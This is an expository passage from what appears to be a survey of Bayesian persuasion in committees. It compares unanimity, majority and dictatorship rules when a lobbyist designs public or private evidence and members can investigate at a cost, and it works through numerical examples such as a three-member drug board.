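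If a majority would block without evidence, a majority likes unanimity at least as well as simple majority, however much the members' interests differ. Its members do at least as well under unanimity as they would from blocking, and no better than that under simple majority. This argument fails if a majority would enact without evidence. Those members may then prefer simple majority, since unanimity could make enactment too rare.

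### How many votes each member would require

Alonso and Câmara compare all the k-majority rules for members who rank the states in the same order. These members agree on which policies are better, but they may disagree about how good a policy has to be to get their vote. One application is a highway overpass paid for by a proportional tax. Everybody prefers an overpass that eases traffic more, but richer residents expect more from it because they pay more for it.

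Suppose the overpass brings each of three residents a benefit of 5 if it works very well, 3 if it works moderately well and 0 if it does nothing. The prior probabilities of these outcomes are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. The tax costs the poorest resident 1, the middle one 2 and the richest 4. The richest therefore wants the overpass only if it works very well, while the other two also want it if it works moderately well. The governor wants the overpass built and designs the best traffic study for that purpose under each voting rule.

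| Votes required | Chance of approval | Poorest resident's payoff | Middle resident's payoff | Richest resident's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Requiring two votes instead of one prevents some useless overpasses, which benefits everybody. Requiring three prevents the rest, but also prevents three-quarters of the moderate ones. The poorest resident, who wanted those, prefers to require two votes, while the other two prefer three.

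Each resident's preferences have a single peak, meaning her payoff rises with k up to some point and then falls. Alonso and Câmara prove that this always holds when members rank the states in the same order. Requiring more votes then has the same effect as giving the decision to a stricter single person, so the cutoff state rises. The higher cutoff helps a member while the additional policies it blocks are ones she dislikes, and hurts her once they are ones she wants. As a result, if a majority would block without evidence, a majority likes every supermajority rule at least as well as simple majority.

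The result is stronger if the members also agree on whether to enact the policy once they know the state. Every member then likes each k-majority rule at least as well as the one requiring one vote fewer, so no member prefers another k-majority rule to unanimity. The lobbyist never has a reason to make a policy fail when all the members want it, so the policies that fail under a stricter rule are ones they all dislike. The three-member drug board and the medicine example are both cases of this. Akkar notes that Bardhi and Guo found the same preference for unanimity when the lobbyist shows all members the same evidence, though it need not hold if the lobbyist can tell members different things.

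### How far the results extend

A shared ranking of the states is essential. Alonso and Câmara describe five members who all want to enact in one state and block in the other two, but who disagree about which of those two is worse. Three of the members prefer requiring either three or five votes to requiring four, so such a committee could make itself worse off by moving part of the way towards unanimity.

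Members also need to have the same prior. If they don't, Alonso and Câmara find that some may no longer prefer unanimity, even if they rank the states in the same order and would agree once they knew the truth. The lobbyist lets through the bad policies that it thinks members consider too unlikely to worry about, and these may not be the least harmful.

A lobbyist who knows the state before designing the experiment does no better than one who doesn't, because members would read an unusual design as a sign of bad news. The members' preferences over rules stay the same if the lobbyist cares about how good the policy is, as long as the lobbyist ranks the states as they do.

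The finding that the strictest member gains nothing is less robust. Alonso and Câmara consider members whose preferences shift slightly and unpredictably after the experiment. If unfavourable shifts are likely enough, the lobbyist designs its experiment for the worst possible shift. Under unanimity, every member then gains strictly from the experiment, provided the prior was too low to guarantee anyone's vote.

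Finding the best experiment can also be very hard. When there are only two states, a lobbyist just has to find the right threshold. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, studied elections with many voters and many states. Under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, they proved that no method can reliably find even a roughly optimal public experiment in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even if voters will follow a recommendation slightly against their interests. A real lobbyist facing a large and varied legislature may therefore do less damage than the theory allows.

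The model also has only one lobbyist. In *Publicly Persuading Voters*, Sun, Schram and Sloof (2024) allow any number of lobbyists, including some who care about the voters' welfare. They look for conditions under which the public evidence takes a simple form.

Alonso and Câmara leave out investigation by individual voters because it is often impossible or too expensive for them. They suggest that future work let voters investigate privately and then deliberate before the vote. Akkar adds the private investigation but not the deliberation.

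## When the lobbyist can tell members different things

In Alonso and Câmara's model, the lobbyist shows every member the same result. A drug firm could instead send each board member her own report. Suppose the firm still commits to a design that everyone knows. Each member can then work out how likely any combination of reports is, but she sees only her own. She can learn from that report and from what her colleagues' reports must have contained for her vote to matter.

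The three-member board again has a prior of 0.4 and thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and approval requires all three votes. The firm runs a separate trial for each member. A good medicine passes all three trials, and a bad one passes each with probability 0.55, independently of the others. A single pass raises a member's belief that the medicine is good only to 0.548, which is too low for the strict member. But her vote matters only if both colleagues vote yes, which they do only if their own trials pass. A bad medicine passes all three trials about one time in six, so if her trial passes and she assumes she is pivotal, her belief is 0.8 and she votes yes. The board approves half the time, as it would after the firm's best public trial.

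No private design can beat that under unanimity. A member with a veto is pivotal exactly when everyone else votes yes, so her yes vote matters in exactly the cases where the board approves. She votes yes only if approved medicines are good with probability at least 0.8, which limits the probability of approval to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove that under unanimity the lobbyist does equally well whether or not members see each other's messages. The same is true if members vote one after another and see the earlier votes.

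### Separate reports under majority rule

Under simple majority, independent reports serve the lobbyist poorly. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to ban cars on certain days and needs two votes out of three. Each member thinks the ban is beneficial with probability 0.3 and wants it if that probability is at least 0.5. The government's best public study always supports a beneficial ban and supports a harmful one with probability 3/7, so the ban passes 60 percent of the time. If each member instead gets an independent study with the same probabilities and votes based only on that study, the ban passes 58 percent of the time. The rate falls because each study supports a harmful ban less than half the time, and a majority of three studies does so even less often.

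Members who consider when their votes matter would not follow these studies. If the ban is beneficial, all three studies favour it, so no single vote can change the outcome. A member with a favourable study can change the outcome only if one colleague has an unfavourable study, which happens only if the ban is harmful.

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, studies such strategic members under every k-majority rule. The lobbyist never does better with separate draws than with a public result, because members also learn from what their colleagues' votes imply. These inferences can help members avoid mistakes. Wang shows that members do at least as well with separate draws as with a public result if the member whose vote completes the majority is not too demanding compared with her colleagues. Otherwise, both sides may prefer the public result.

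### How a majority can approve almost everything

The lobbyist gains much more if it can coordinate the messages. In another design from Kerman and colleagues, the government hires an honest economist, who reports to one member chosen at random, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. If the ban is harmful, either two members get a favourable report, which is just enough to pass it, or none do. If everyone votes on her own report, the ban passes 75 percent of the time. But a member with a favourable report again decides the outcome only if the ban is harmful, so a strategic member would vote no. This is the "swing voter's curse", in which a partly informed member is pivotal only when she should vote against the option she favours.

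To persuade strategic members, the firm needs yes messages to be decisive only when the medicine is good. The following design for the drug board under simple majority adapts one from *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019).

| Who receives a yes message | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members | 0.9 | 0.9 | Enacts |
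| Two members, chosen at random | 0.1 | 0 | Enacts |
| One member, chosen at random | 0 | 0.1 | Blocks |

Everyone else receives a no message. Suppose each member expects her colleagues to follow their messages. Consider a member who receives a yes. If both colleagues also received a yes, their votes are enough for approval. If neither did, the board blocks the medicine however she votes. Her vote matters only if exactly one colleague also received a yes, and then the medicine is certainly good, so she votes yes. The vote of a member who receives a no matters only if exactly one colleague received a yes, and then the medicine is certainly bad, so she votes no. The same reasoning applies to all three members, however strict they are.

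The board approves every good medicine and 90 percent of bad ones. Overall, it approves 94 percent of medicines, compared with 67 percent after the best public trial. Yet a yes message raises a member's estimate of the probability that the medicine is good only from 0.4 to 0.41. The expected payoffs are −0.14 for the lenient member, −0.27 for the middle member and −0.44 for the strict member.

The firm can bring approval as close to certainty as it likes by replacing 0.9 with a number closer to 1. Bardhi and Guo prove that this is possible under every k-majority rule except unanimity. The lobbyist needs at least k yes votes, while each member considers only the case of exactly k. If k is less than N, the lobbyist can usually get more than k yes votes and make sure that exactly k members vote yes only when the policy is good. This doesn't work under unanimity, because k equals N and the lobbyist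 can't get more than k votes.

Private messages therefore strengthen the case for unanimity on this board. The lenient member expects 0.3 under unanimity with either a public trial or private messages. Under simple majority, she expects 0.13 with a public trial but −0.14 or worse with private messages. The other two members also lose more from giving up their vetoes with private messages than with a public trial.

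### What can restrain the lobbyist

The design depends on members not comparing messages. If all three received a yes and said so, their belief would return to 0.4, because this combination is equally likely for good and bad medicines, and they would all vote no. If members always shared their messages, the board would approve only 4 percent of medicines. Bardhi and Guo point out that a round of discussion doesn't guarantee this, because there is always an equilibrium in which members ignore what their colleagues say and vote on their own messages. There is also an equilibrium in which members share truthfully, provided they would all agree after pooling their information, as they would here. Even without discussion, the board could settle on an equilibrium in which everyone votes no, so the 94 percent figure assumes that members play the equilibrium the lobbyist prefers.

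A personal penalty for voting yes, such as public criticism, would also disrupt the design. A member with a yes message is pivotal less than 3 percent of the time, so a penalty of 0.03 would outweigh even the lenient member's expected gain from following the message. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes with such penalties. The lobbyist still gains from private messages by exploiting differences in the members' penalties, and members with lower penalties are more likely to vote for its policy when it is bad. But the 2018 working paper adds that the lobbyist cannot make approval certain if no member, deciding alone, would vote yes without persuasion. Majority rule still limits the lobbyist somewhat here, because each member who votes yes needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

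*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), an earlier paper with a different model, instead restricts the messages so that yes messages to more members are never worse news about the policy than yes messages to fewer. The 94 percent design breaks this condition, because two yes messages prove that the medicine is good, while three leave the belief that it is good at 0.4. Chan, Li and Wang think the condition is natural if the lobbyist runs several independent studies and chooses which ones to show each member. Their formula gives the following best design for the drug board under simple majority.

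| Who receives a yes message | Probability if good | Probability if bad |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and middle members | 0.733 | 0.444 |
| Middle and strict members | 0.267 | 0 |
| Lenient and strict members | 0 | 0.044 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.511 |

Exactly two members receive a yes whenever the board approves, so each of them is pivotal. The lenient member doesn't know which colleague is voting with her. The probability that the medicine is good and she receives a yes is 0.4 × 0.733 = 0.293, and the probability that it is bad and she receives a yes is 0.6 × 0.489, also 0.293. After receiving a yes, she therefore believes the medicine is good with probability 0.5, just enough for her to vote yes. The same calculation gives exactly 0.6 for the middle member and 0.8 for the strict one.

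With private messages, the board approves 69 percent of medicines, only slightly more than with a public trial. To win the middle member's vote in a public trial, the firm has to raise everyone's belief to 0.6, more than the 0.5 the lenient member needs. Private messages let the firm give the lenient member weaker evidence and use the difference to win the strict member's vote some of the time. Under unanimity, private messages give the firm no advantage because only the whole board can approve, so whenever a member's vote matters, she knows that everyone else is voting yes.

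Some members may not consider whether their vote is pivotal. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, prove that when members vote only on their own messages, public communication is best for the lobbyist if and only if some member has a veto. In their example, a chief executive wants shareholders with seven votes between them to approve an acquisition. Each shareholder initially thinks it is profitable with probability 1/3, and votes for it if that probability rises to at least 1/2. With a public report, the chief executive wins approval with probability 2/3. If one shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, private messages raise this to 11/12, because the chief executive can mislead a different bare majority each time. If the largest shareholder has four votes, she has a veto because every majority must include her, and the probability is 2/3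 again.

The role of the veto is less clear when members are strategic, because public communication can then be best even if nobody has a veto. Kerman, Herings and Karos ask what the lobbyist can achieve if it must also be an equilibrium for members to vote according to their own messages. Under any rule short of unanimity, the lobbyist's best design then ensures that no member is ever pivotal. For the car ban, this rules out messages that win over only two of the three members, so the government's chance of winning falls back to 60 percent. With five members and three required votes, the government could send favourable reports on a harmful ban to four members at a time and win 67.5 percent of the time.

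### Members responsible for different parts of a proposal

In Bardhi and Guo's model, each regulator may care about a different aspect of a project, and these aspects can be correlated without being identical. Under what they call general persuasion, the message a regulator receives can depend on every aspect, while under individual persuasion it can depend only on her own.

If approval must be unanimous, general persuasion does not benefit one or more of the most demanding members, though it may benefit more lenient ones. If the aspects are always good or bad together, the outcome is the same as in the drug board's public trial under unanimity.

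Individual persuasion can sort members into three groups. The most lenient approve whether their own aspect is good or bad, an intermediate group gets partial information about theirs, and the most demanding may learn the whole truth. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three members would lose 41, 40 and 39 times as much from a bad aspect as they would gain from a good one. The lobbyist tells the strictest member the truth about her aspect. The second member still receives a yes message 61 percent of the time when her aspect is bad, and the third 64 percent of the time when hers is. The strictest member expects to gain 0.25 from the lobbyist's evidence, and the other two expect to gain nothing.

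The lobbyist loses some approvals by being honest with the strictest member, but that member's yes vote becomes good news about the other aspects too, so weaker evidence will persuade her colleagues. Bardhi and Guo call her an "information guard". The lobbyist is fully honest with her only if there are at least three members, the aspects are neither nearly independent nor nearly identical, and members see each other's test designs. If each saw only her own, the lobbyist would be tempted to get the strictest member to approve a few bad cases without the others knowing.

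Under unanimity, the lobbyist likes general persuasion at least as well as individual persuasion, and the strictest member likes individual persuasion at least as well as general. Under any other k-majority rule, every member prefers individual persuasion, because general persuasion makes approval practically certain and individual persuasion never does. Bardhi and Guo conclude that committees should require unanimity when a lobbyist speaks to members privately and can offer each of them evidence on every aspect. They don't solve for the best individual messages under other rules, so their results don't establish that unanimity is the best rule when each member receives evidence only on her own aspect.

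### Members who already have free information

A lobbyist can manipulate members even when they already have private information. Suppose the prior is 0.4, every member has u = 1, and each has a free private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Without a lobbyist, a board of seven that votes on its signals by simple majority is right 87 percent of the time. The firm's best public trial leaves the board with a belief of either 0 or 0.7. At 0.7, an unfavourable signal lowers a member's belief only to 0.5, so all seven vote yes regardless of their signals. The board is then right 83 percent of the time, whether it has one member or seven.

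The trial helps a single member, who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time, but it hurts the board of seven by making the members' signals useless. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) finds more generally that when members are identical and vote by simple majority, a biased expert's public message never harms a lone decision-maker but always harms a committee of seven or more. With such an expert, no committee needs more than five members.

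Heese and Lauermann study large elections in which voters have different preferences and receive free signals. Some voters are partisans who always vote the same way. Without a lobbyist, the majority almost certainly chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth. Neither a public message nor messages drawn independently for each voter would change this. But with correlated private messages, the lobbyist can produce any outcome in some equilibrium, even one where the majority enacts bad policies and blocks good ones.

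To reverse the right decision in this way, the lobbyist usually sends everyone a true message, but occasionally sends almost everyone a blank message and a few voters a false one. Voters with blank messages rely on their own signals and preferences, so the vote is fairly close. Voters with a clear message vote more alike, which makes a tie far less likely. A voter who receives the message "good" therefore reasons that if her vote decides the outcome, most others probably received blanks and her message is one of the few false ones, so she votes no. As a result, in the usual case almost everyone except the partisans votes against a true message. Free signals do little to prevent this, because in a large election a tie is much stronger evidence than any one voter's signal.

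The lobbyist's success isn't guaranteed, because the same messages can also lead to an equilibrium in which the majority decides correctly. But the lobbyist doesn't need a huge electorate to succeed. In one of Heese and Lauermann's numerical examples, the lobbyist gets its preferred policy from 11 voters 93 percent of the time. In another, with 199 voters, it almost always succeeds even though 40 percent of them ignore whether they are pivotal.

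Requiring a supermajority doesn't help either, because the same messages work for any required share of votes, as long as neither side's partisans can decide the outcome alone. Unanimity falls outside this range, but in a large electorate with some committed opponents, it would block every policy, good or bad.

On a small board without such opponents, a veto still guarantees each member at least 0, whatever messages the lobbyist sends, because she can always vote no. This protects members with no information of their own, who would block without the lobbyist and get 0 anyway. Members with free signals might have expected more than 0 without the lobbyist, and the veto doesn't guarantee that they keep it.

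## One decision-maker who can check the lobbyist's evidence

In the last examples, members received free signals whether they wanted them or not. A member who has to pay for evidence can see the result of the firm's trial before deciding how much more to learn. The simplest case is the one-member board with a threshold of 0.8 and a prior of 0.4. When its member could not investigate, she gained nothing from the trial that was best for the firm.

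### What an investigation costs

In Akkar's model, a member can choose any experiment she likes, just as the lobbyist can, but she pays more for one that moves her beliefs further. The price comes from a convex function c, meaning one whose graph curves upward. If she starts at the interim belief r and her investigation can leave her with various posterior beliefs q, she pays

cost = (average of c(q)) − c(r).

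Because the function c curves upward, its average over spread-out beliefs is higher than its value at their mean. The cost is therefore never negative, and it grows as the evidence gets stronger. Economists call such a cost uniformly posterior-separable. It is separable because each posterior belief adds its own term, and uniform because c is the same whatever belief the member starts from.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives two examples of investigation costs, one based on entropy and the other on variance. Entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), measures the member's uncertainty when her belief is q. It is highest at a belief of 0.5 and zero when she is certain. In the first example, the cost is proportional to how much she expects entropy to fall. The second uses c(q) = κq², which makes the cost κ times the variance of her posterior belief. With κ = 2.5, an investigation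 that moves her from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9 costs 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. Learning the whole truth from 0.8 would cost 0.4, which is more than it could be worth to her.

Under such a cost, the cost of a test depends on the member's initial belief. A test that is right 80 percent of the time costs 0.225 if she starts at 0.5, but only about 0.038 if she starts at 0.9, because it then changes her beliefs much less. This kind of cost fits reading and thinking better than it fits buying tests from a laboratory that charges fixed prices.

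The form also makes costs add up across stages. If a member investigates twice, the value of c at the intermediate beliefs enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, and her total cost is the same as if she had gone straight to the final beliefs. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) proves that, given one other axiom, this additivity holds for uniformly posterior-separable costs and no others.

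### Where she starts and where she stops

In terms of her threshold t, the member expects (q − t)/t from enacting at a belief q, and 0 from blocking. By the time she chooses an investigation, r is fixed and so is c(r). She therefore wants the spread of posterior beliefs with the highest average of

(payoff from the better decision at q) − κq².

The graph of this expression has two arcs that meet in a kink at t. As in the lobbyist's problem, the best choice is given by whichever straight line between two points on the graph is highest at the current belief, r. This line touches the left arc at some belief a, where she blocks, and the right arc at b, where she enacts. If r lies between a and b, the line is above the graph and she investigates. Otherwise, she does best by deciding at once.

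At each point of contact, the line has the same slope as the arc. The slopes are −2κa on the left and 1/t − 2κb on the right, and setting them equal gives

b − a = 1/(2κt).

The line must also pass through both points, so the rise in the graph between a and b equals the slope times the distance:

(b − t)/t − κb² + κa² = −2κa(b − a).

This simplifies to (b − t)/t = κ(b − a)². Substituting the distance gives b − t = 1/(4κt), so the two beliefs are

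a = t − 1/(4κt) and b = t + 1/(4κt),

as long as both lie between 0 and 1. With t = 0.8 and κ = 2.5, they are 0.675 and 0.925. The upper one is her persuasion threshold, the lowest belief at which she would enact without investigating.

Neither formula contains the interim belief r, so a member who starts at 0.7 and one who starts at 0.9 stop at the same two beliefs. The first reaches 0.925 only 10 percent of the time, and the second reaches it 90 percent of the time. Neither member wants an investigation with more than two possible results. If two results both led her to enact, telling them apart would take extra investigation without changing her decision.

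She investigates at intermediate beliefs because the evidence is most likely to change her decision there. At 0.8, an investigation is worth 0.078 to her and costs 0.039. At 0.85, investigating leaves her only 0.014 better off than approving the medicine immediately, and this advantage falls to zero at 0.925. Below 0.675, she would need so much favorable evidence to approve the medicine that investigating isn't worth the cost.

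Entropy cost produces the same pattern with slightly different numbers. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) gives formulas for the thresholds. With an entropy cost parameter of 0.8, small investigations near a belief of 0.8 cost about the same as before, and the thresholds are 0.66 and 0.90. The results under the two costs differ more when information costs less. Under entropy cost, the last step to certainty always costs more than it is worth, whereas under quadratic cost with κ below about 1.56, the member would insist on certainty before approving.

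### What the threat to investigate is worth

Suppose the firm ran the trial that was best when the member could not investigate. That trial passes half the time, and a pass leaves her belief at 0.8. She would now investigate after every pass and approve after only half of those investigations. The firm's chance of approval would drop from 50 percent to 25 percent.

The firm does better by raising her belief after a pass to 0.925, which is high enough that she no longer wants to investigate. Its best trial leaves her belief at either 0 or 0.925. These must average to 0.4, so the medicine passes with probability 0.4/0.925 = 0.432. Every good medicine still passes, but a bad one passes only 5.4 percent of the time, down from 16.7 percent. The member's expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.068, and she never investigates.

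| Price of information κ | Persuasion threshold | Enacts overall | Enacts if bad | Member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot investigate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.481 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.036 |
| 2.5 | 0.925 | 0.432 | 0.054 | 0.068 |
| 1.5625 or less | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

Without the firm, her ability to investigate would not have helped her either, because she would start at 0.4, far below 0.675, and block at once. Together, the trial and the threat to investigate give her about two-thirds of what a perfect trial would.

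The decision-maker gains after a pass because, at a belief of 0.925, she strictly prefers enacting to blocking, though she is indifferent between enacting at once and investigating. The firm has to leave her that surplus, or she will investigate. This threat is credible because she prefers to investigate at any belief between 0.675 and 0.925, whereas Alonso and Câmara doubted that members would keep a promise to block.

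### Why the lobbyist leaves nothing to find

The lack of investigation in the example holds more generally. Matysková and Montes (2023) prove that if the cost of investigating is uniformly posterior-separable, there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker never investigates. Their result allows any finite number of states and decisions and any preferences for the two players.

The proof begins by showing that the decision-maker never wants to investigate again after her best investigation, whatever belief it leads her to. If she did, she could have included the second investigation in the first. Because costs add up across stages, the combined investigation would have cost no more than the two separately, so she would have chosen it from the start.

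Suppose the lobbyist's experiment sometimes leaves the decision-maker with a belief at which she investigates. At no cost, the lobbyist can run a more detailed experiment that takes her directly to the beliefs she would have reached by investigating. She then makes the same decisions as before without investigating, so the lobbyist is no worse off and she saves the cost of investigating. Repeating this for every such belief removes all investigation.

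In the drug example, the firm can start from the trial that leaves the member's belief at 0 or 0.8 and replace her follow-up investigation with its own evidence. The new trial leaves her belief at 0 half the time, at 0.675 a quarter of the time and at 0.925 a quarter of the time. The chance of approval is still 25 percent. She blocks at 0.675, so the firm can gain by splitting that belief further into 0 and 0.925, which raises the chance of approval to 43 percent.

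Matysková and Montes also show that the lobbyist needs to consider only beliefs at the edges of the regions where the decision-maker doesn't investigate. Here those are 0, 0.675, 0.925 and 1. To average 0.4, the firm must combine 0 with one of the other three, which gives approval with probability 0, 0.432 or 0.4 respectively. With many states and decisions, this saves having to calculate what the decision-maker would find out at every belief where she does investigate.

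The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium without investigation, but there may be others with investigation in which the lobbyist doesn't care who produces the evidence. With two states and two decisions, no equilibrium involves investigation if the lobbyist gains anything from persuasion. Matysková (2018), an earlier paper with the same title, compares the result to the revelation principle, the idea in mechanism design that a designer can do for people whatever they would have done themselves. Akkar applies a case of the theorem to committees in which only one member's vote counts.

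### When cheaper investigation backfires

Cheaper information can never help the lobbyist. It makes the decision-maker willing to investigate at more beliefs, which leaves the lobbyist fewer beliefs at which the decision-maker will decide without investigating. In the table, the firm's chance of approval falls from 50 percent to 40 percent as the price drops.

Matysková and Montes prove that cheaper investigation never hurts the decision-maker when there are two states and two decisions, the lobbyist gains from persuasion at every price of investigation, and certain exact ties don't occur. If the lobbyist and decision-maker would agree on the decision once they knew the truth, the lobbyist reveals everything at any price. If the lobbyist always wants the same decision, as the firm does, it must offer stronger evidence as the price falls.

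When there are more decisions to choose from, easier investigation can hurt both sides. Matysková and Montes give an example with an extreme and a conservative player. Suppose a minister can raise or lower a tax by one or two steps, or leave it alone. The right direction is up or down with equal probability. If the direction were known, the minister, who is the extreme player, would want to move two steps, and her conservative adviser would want her to move one. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen change and their preferred one. The adviser designs a public study, and the minister can then investigate further, which lowers her payoff by λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of her beliefs.

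A perfect study would move the minister two steps in the right direction, which is further than the adviser wants. So the adviser holds back some evidence to keep her at one step. The table shows the results of the formulas for several prices.

| Minister's price λ | Study points the right way | Steps taken | Minister's payoff | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot investigate | 87.5% | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
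| 15 | 84.4% | 1 | −2.25 | −0.62 |
| 6 | 79.2% | 1 | −2.67 | −0.83 |
| 5.9 or less | 100% | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A minister who is 87.5 percent sure of the direction is indifferent between one step and two, which is when more evidence would be useful to her. To stop her from looking for it, the adviser has to leave her far enough below 87.5 percent, because above it she would take two steps. The adviser therefore prevents an investigation by supplying less evidence, whereas the drug firm did it by supplying more. The minister would be better off if she could commit to not investigating, unless information is so easy for her to get that the adviser gives up and reveals everything.

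If the roles are reversed, the price makes no difference. A conservative minister never moves more than one step, even when she knows the truth. Her adviser would like her to move two, but can at best ensure that the one step is in the right direction, so the study reveals everything.

### When the lobbyist wants her to investigate

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker's information costs follow the same rule at every interim belief. Matysková and Montes give an example in which they don't. The decision-maker can reject a proposal, accept a limited version or accept it in full. Her information costs fall as her interim belief rises from about 0.55 to 0.88, perhaps because someone who already knows a good deal also knows where to look. From a prior of 0.5, the lobbyist's best experiment moves her belief to either 0 or about 0.75. At 0.75 she investigates, and her belief moves to either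 0.19, where she rejects the proposal, or 0.81, where she accepts it in full.

The lobbyist could produce those two beliefs itself, but it prefers to let the decision-maker investigate. If its own evidence had brought her belief to 0.81, investigating would be easier for her than it was at 0.75, so she would investigate further and sometimes reject the proposal. Leaving the work to her gives the lobbyist an expected payoff of 1.21, compared with 1.14 from the best experiment that leaves her nothing to investigate.

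The theorem can also fail if the decision-maker has only one test available. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, whose work Matysková and Montes discuss, study a decision-maker who can pay a fixed fee for a test of fixed precision. Matysková and Montes independently explored a similar case, and their method also applies to the drug board. Suppose the only check available to the member is right 90 percent of the time.

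| Fee for the check | Beliefs after the firm's trial | Does she ever check? | Enacts if good | Enacts if bad | Member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 or 0.96 | Yes, at 0.34 | 0.924 | 0.106 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0 or 0.92 | No | 1 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| No check available | 0 or 0.8 | No | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |

The member is more than three times better off when a check costs 0.05 than when it costs 0.01. When the fee is 0.01, she is willing to check even at a belief of 0.34, and a favourable result raises her belief to 0.82, just enough for her to approve. If the firm had brought her to 0.82 with its own evidence, she would have paid for a check before approving. The firm therefore leaves her at 0.34 most of the time, where she uses up her only check. When the fee is 0.05, she won't check unless her belief is at least 0.46, and the firm does better by giving her evidence strong enough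 that she doesn't check.

This trick is impossible with flexible investigation, because she would choose a check that left her at 0.925 instead of 0.82. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier likewise find that a decision-maker may want to commit to a worse way of getting information. Matysková and Montes attribute this to the test's rigidity, which the lobbyist can exploit even with two states and two decisions.

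*Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) studies another rigid technology, in which the decision-maker pays for a chance to learn the exact truth. In one example, an online shop earns a commission on each sale of a product priced at 0.6, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If customers can't check quality, the shop recommends everything above 0.2, which makes the average recommended product worth exactly its price. If a customer can pay 0.01 for a 90 percent chance of learning the quality, the shop recommends only products above 0.34, and tells customers to buy at once if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92.

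The remaining recommended products are the best and the worst, and the shop leaves customers to check those themselves. Checking is most useful when a product could turn out to be either very good or clearly not worth its price. Mixing these two groups lets the shop sell the products in between without a check. Its sales still fall from 80 percent of products to 52 percent, and customers, who gained nothing before, now benefit.

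## Why rule by the most demanding member beats every other voting rule

Suppose all three members of the drug board, whose indifference thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, can investigate at the same quadratic cost as the lone member, with κ = 2.5. A member with indifference threshold t who decided alone would have a persuasion threshold of t + 1/(4κt), which is 0.7 for the lenient member, 0.767 for the middle one and 0.925 for the strict one.

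Akkar calls the member with the highest persuasion threshold the most demanding member. The paper's main theorem (posted July 2025, revised August 2025) is that a committee facing a lobbyist can do no better than to let the most demanding member decide alone. On this board, the statute should leave the decision to the strict member and make the other two advisers.

### What the theorem compares

The theorem covers more than k-majority rules. Akkar allows each member to have any set of possible votes, such as yes and no or a score from 0 to 10. A voting rule turns each combination of votes into a probability of enactment. These rules include weighted votes, vetoes for only some members, and rules with a lottery, such as the one that reverses a 3–2 vote one time in ten.

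A voting rule is dominant if, compared with every other rule, it leads the committee to pass good policies at least as often and block bad ones at least as often, without any member spending more on investigating.

Most pairs of rules cannot be ranked this way. Suppose each of five members has a free check that is right 80 percent of the time and votes according to its result. Requiring five votes instead of three cuts the approval rate for bad medicines from 5.8 percent to 0.03 percent, but also cuts the rate for good ones from 94 percent to 33 percent. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a bad medicine does.

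With a dominant rule, nobody has to make that judgement. Member i's expected payoff is

p · u_i · P(enact | good) − (1 − p) · P(enact | bad) − her spending on investigation,

and a dominant rule is at least as good for her in each of the three terms. Every member therefore likes it at least as well as any other rule, whatever her u_i. So would patients who are not on the board, if they want good medicines approved and bad ones blocked. Only the firm has reason to object.

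The paper's abstract describes every other rule as less likely to enact a good policy, more likely to enact a bad one and more burdensome for each member. This is stronger than the theorem, which allows ties, such as the one between unanimity and the strict member's dictatorship when nobody can investigate.

### What happens when one member decides

Suppose the statute names one member as dictator. Let t be her indifference threshold, and let a and b be the beliefs at which she stops investigating, where b is her persuasion threshold. Akkar's Lemma 1 shows that the other members do not investigate, because their votes cannot affect the outcome. The dictator behaves as a lone decision-maker would, investigating only while her belief is between a and b.

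This tells the lobbyist how likely she is to enact after any result. If the trial leaves her at belief r, the probability is

- 0 if r is at most a,
- (r − a)/(b − a) if r is between a and b,
- 1 if r is at least b.

None of these is more than r/b. Between a and b, for example, (r − a)/(b − a) is at most r/b because r is at most b. Since the beliefs after the trial must average to the prior p, no trial can raise the probability of enactment above p/b. A trial that leaves her belief at either 0 or b achieves exactly p/b, so it is the lobbyist's best choice when the prior is below b. If the prior is b or higher, she enacts without the lobbyist's help.

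Nobody investigates in this equilibrium, which is a case of the theorem by Matysková and Montes about a single decision-maker. The dictator also never blocks a good policy, because only a bad one can produce a belief of 0. A bad policy still passes with probability

p(1 − b) / (b(1 − p)),

which falls as b rises. The choice between dictators therefore comes down to who has the highest b. The table shows the three possible dictatorships on the drug board, with a prior of 0.4.

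| Dictator | Persuasion threshold | Enacts overall | Enacts if bad | Lenient member's payoff | Middle member's payoff | Strict member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.095 | −0.071 |
| Middle | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.203 | 0.278 | 0.145 | −0.022 |
| Strict | 0.925 | 0.432 | 0.054 | 0.368 | 0.234 | 0.068 |

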